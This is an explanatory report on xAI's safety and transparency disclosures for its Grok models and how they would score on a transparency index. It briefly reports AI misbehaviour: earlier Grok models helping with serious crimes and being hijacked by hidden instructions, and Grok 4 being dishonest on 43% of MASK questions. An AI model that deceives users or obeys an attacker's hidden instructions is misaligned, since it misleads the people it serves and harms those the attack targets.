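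### Did xAI publish a model card for Grok 3?

xAI released Grok 3 with a launch post and no model card. Its first card, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, came out with the final framework in August 2025 and covered Grok 4. On July 17, Fortune (2025) had reported that xAI released Grok 4, like earlier versions, without publishing safety tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the company had committed to be open about its risk assessments.

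xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) does contain one admission about the earlier models. xAI wrote that previous generations of Grok had shown a willingness to help with serious crimes and a susceptibility to hijacking, in which an attacker's hidden instructions redirect the model. It gave no figures for them. For Grok 4, it reported these results for the version it offers through its API:

| Test | What the figure measures | Grok 4 |
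|---|---|---|
| xAI's refusal test | Harmful requests that the model answered | 0% |
| AgentHarm | Harmful multi-step tasks that the model agreed to do | 14% |
| AgentDojo | Hijacking attempts that succeeded | 2% |
| MASK | Questions on which the model was dishonest | 43% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Correct answers, with safeguards removed | 60% |

The team could not find results of this kind for Grok 3. If it had scored Grok 4 instead, the card might still not have earned the point for risk results, because a company has to publish them when it releases the model and xAI published them more than a month later. The card would also have missed the point for the effect of its mitigations, which requires results from before and after they were applied. xAI wrote that its safeguards greatly reduced harmful answers and deception, but it published only the results with the safeguards in place.

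The card also lets readers check only one of xAI's two thresholds. The MASK result of 43% is below the limit of 50%, but xAI gave no result for the restricted biology and chemistry questions. The LessWrong forum version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out this gap and calls the thresholds "near-meaningless". AI Lab Watch mainly objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI system pursues goals that lead to disaster. That is a serious criticism of the policy, but it would not affect the index score, which measures only disclosure.

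### The system prompts and the rules for users

xAI earned its system prompt point for a public repository. In the Grok 4 card, it promises to publish the prompts for its consumer products. It also sends hidden instructions to the model on behalf of business customers: according to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated September 19, a fixed text in the API reminds the model of the safety policy. The repository can lag behind the products, too. xAI apparently added instructions against misuse to Grok's prompt in late August 2025 and published them later, according to an update to the LessWrong post. One complete prompt is enough for the point, so neither limitation puts it at risk.

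Stanford CRFM quotes xAI's acceptable use policy and privacy policy without dating them. In the acceptable use policy, xAI tells customers to "be a good human", obey the law and avoid harming people. It also forbids them to get around Grok's safeguards unless they belong to an official testing team or have xAI's approval. An outside researcher who tests the safeguards without permission therefore breaks the rules. xAI had not said whether it would take legal action against researchers acting in good faith, so it scored zero on the indicator covering that question, although the policy helped it earn points on other indicators.

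xAI missed the point for data retention and deletion because its privacy policy doesn't explain whether a deleted conversation also leaves the training set. Stanford CRFM's sample answer is that the company removes the data before it next retrains the model. xAI's business FAQ promises to delete business customers' prompts and answers automatically within 30 days, with exceptions, but that promise also covers only stored copies. The omission matters because xAI has since disclosed that it trained every Grok model except Grok 1 partly on data from users.

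### What have new laws required xAI to disclose?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. xAI renamed and revised its framework on December 30, 2025, two days before the law took effect. xAI kept both thresholds and adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The earlier framework had focused on incidents that caused more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

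The revision contains one improvement that would probably earn credit on the index's model theft indicator, which requires specific security measures. In August, xAI claimed that its security could stop a motivated thief without state backing, but it described few of its measures. In December, it added that it encrypts model weights, restricts access according to employees' roles and monitors for unauthorized transfers.

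The same document ends with a training-data disclosure under another California law, AB 2013. This disclosure is especially relevant to the 2025 score because it names Grok 3:

- **Sources:** xAI lists public internet data, data that other companies produced for it, data from users and contractors, and data it generated internally. The team gave OpenAI no point for a similar list, so this might not earn one either.
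- **Size:** xAI gives "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" for its models as a group, which is too vague for the index.
- **Licensing:** xAI states that it bought or licensed some datasets but doesn't name the sellers.
- **Training stages:** xAI describes pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and several types of reinforcement learning. This could earn the point for model stages.

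xAI also challenged AB 2013 in court. In *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*, filed in late December 2025, it argued that the law would force it to give up trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech.

xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored only slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about downstream matters such as usage policies.

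The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not they signed the code. For models on the EU market before August 2025, such as Grok 3, the deadline is August 2027. In its template for the summary, the European Commission asks for the names of web crawlers and the services that supplied user data. A complete summary from xAI could therefore answer some of the questions about data that its California disclosure leaves open.

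### What has xAI published in 2026?

xAI has continued to publish model cards, and they have become more informative about training. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated November 17, the company described training on examples of good responses to harmless and harmful requests. It also described filters that block requests involving biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), dated April 7, adds that the company first trains the model to reason about its refusal policy, then uses reinforcement learning to improve its judgment about what to refuse. xAI had disclosed no such post-training mitigations for Grok 3.

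Two later documents, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), disclose that the company gave both models extra training on anonymized data from people's work in the coding tool Cursor. The Grok 4.6 card, dated August 12, also names Grok 4.5 as the source of example answers used to train the new model, and lists the skills xAI targeted with reinforcement learning, including office work, coding and computer-aided design. It has sections on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), self-harm and honesty. Five days later, xAI issued a revision that corrected four sets of results, including those for self-harm and MASK.

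But the framework became less specific about thresholds. In the version that took effect on June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) used terms from the EU code and named four main areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It promised to release a model only if the risks were acceptable. It referred to risk tiers and thresholds but did not state the tiers, name the tests or repeat either of its earlier numerical limits. The 2025 framework gave a limit that readers could compare with Grok 4's MASK score. Without such a limit, xAI's score for risk thresholds would probably return to zero.

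### Which zeros would change under the 2025 questions?

The home page of Stanford CRFM's index shows the December 2025 edition and gives no later score for xAI. The table below estimates how some of xAI's zeros from that edition would change if the index team scored Grok 4.6 on the same questions.

| Indicator | Relevant disclosure | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Risks considered | Four risk areas in the 2026 framework | Point |
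| Results of risk tests | Safety sections of the Grok 4.6 card | Point, if xAI published the card at release |
| Post-training mitigations | Refusal training in the 2026 framework and earlier cards | Point |
| Protection of model weights | Encryption, access controls and monitoring | Point |
| Capabilities targeted in post-training | Skills listed in the Grok 4.6 card | Point |
| Model stages | Training outline in the Grok 4.6 card | Point |
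| Learning objectives at each stage | Partly described in the Grok 4.6 card | Uncertain |
| Models it derives from | xAI describes Grok 4.6 as an extension of Grok 4.5 | Uncertain |
| Synthetic data sources; synthetic data purpose | Grok 4.5 named as one source of example answers | Uncertain |
| Data acquisition methods | General list of sources | Uncertain |
| Risk thresholds | No numerical limits in the 2026 framework | Zero |
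| Data size; training compute | No figures in the training outline | Zero |
| Basic model properties | "1.5T-scale", without the architecture | Zero |

If xAI kept its original 14 points, the six likely points would raise its score to 20, and earning all five uncertain points as well would raise it to 25. A score of 25 would be above Mistral's 2025 score of 18 but below Alibaba's 26 and the average of about 41. Most of the gains would come from information about risks, safeguards and training methods. xAI's model cards and California disclosure add much less about the size and contents of its training data.

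Rescoring Grok 3 itself would change less. The California disclosure could earn the point for model stages, and the security measures might earn the point for protection of weights. Those two points would raise its score to 16. The newer cards would not help because they report results for other models.

### How does the AI Safety Index differ?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) assesses how well AI companies manage the dangers of their technology. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, collected evidence until November 8, 2025, so it could consider xAI's final framework and its model cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. None of these documents appears in the transparency report on Grok 3.

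The institute concluded that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards, independent oversight and credible long-term plans for managing risk, and that the rest of the industry was far behind on basic transparency and governance. It called on all companies to replace general statements about existential safety with safeguards backed by evidence.

The same xAI document could therefore score very differently on the two indexes. Under the transparency index's rules, the August 2025 framework would probably earn a point for disclosing that xAI can deploy a model that is dishonest on up to half of the MASK questions. A safety assessment also depends on whether that limit is strict enough to prevent harm.
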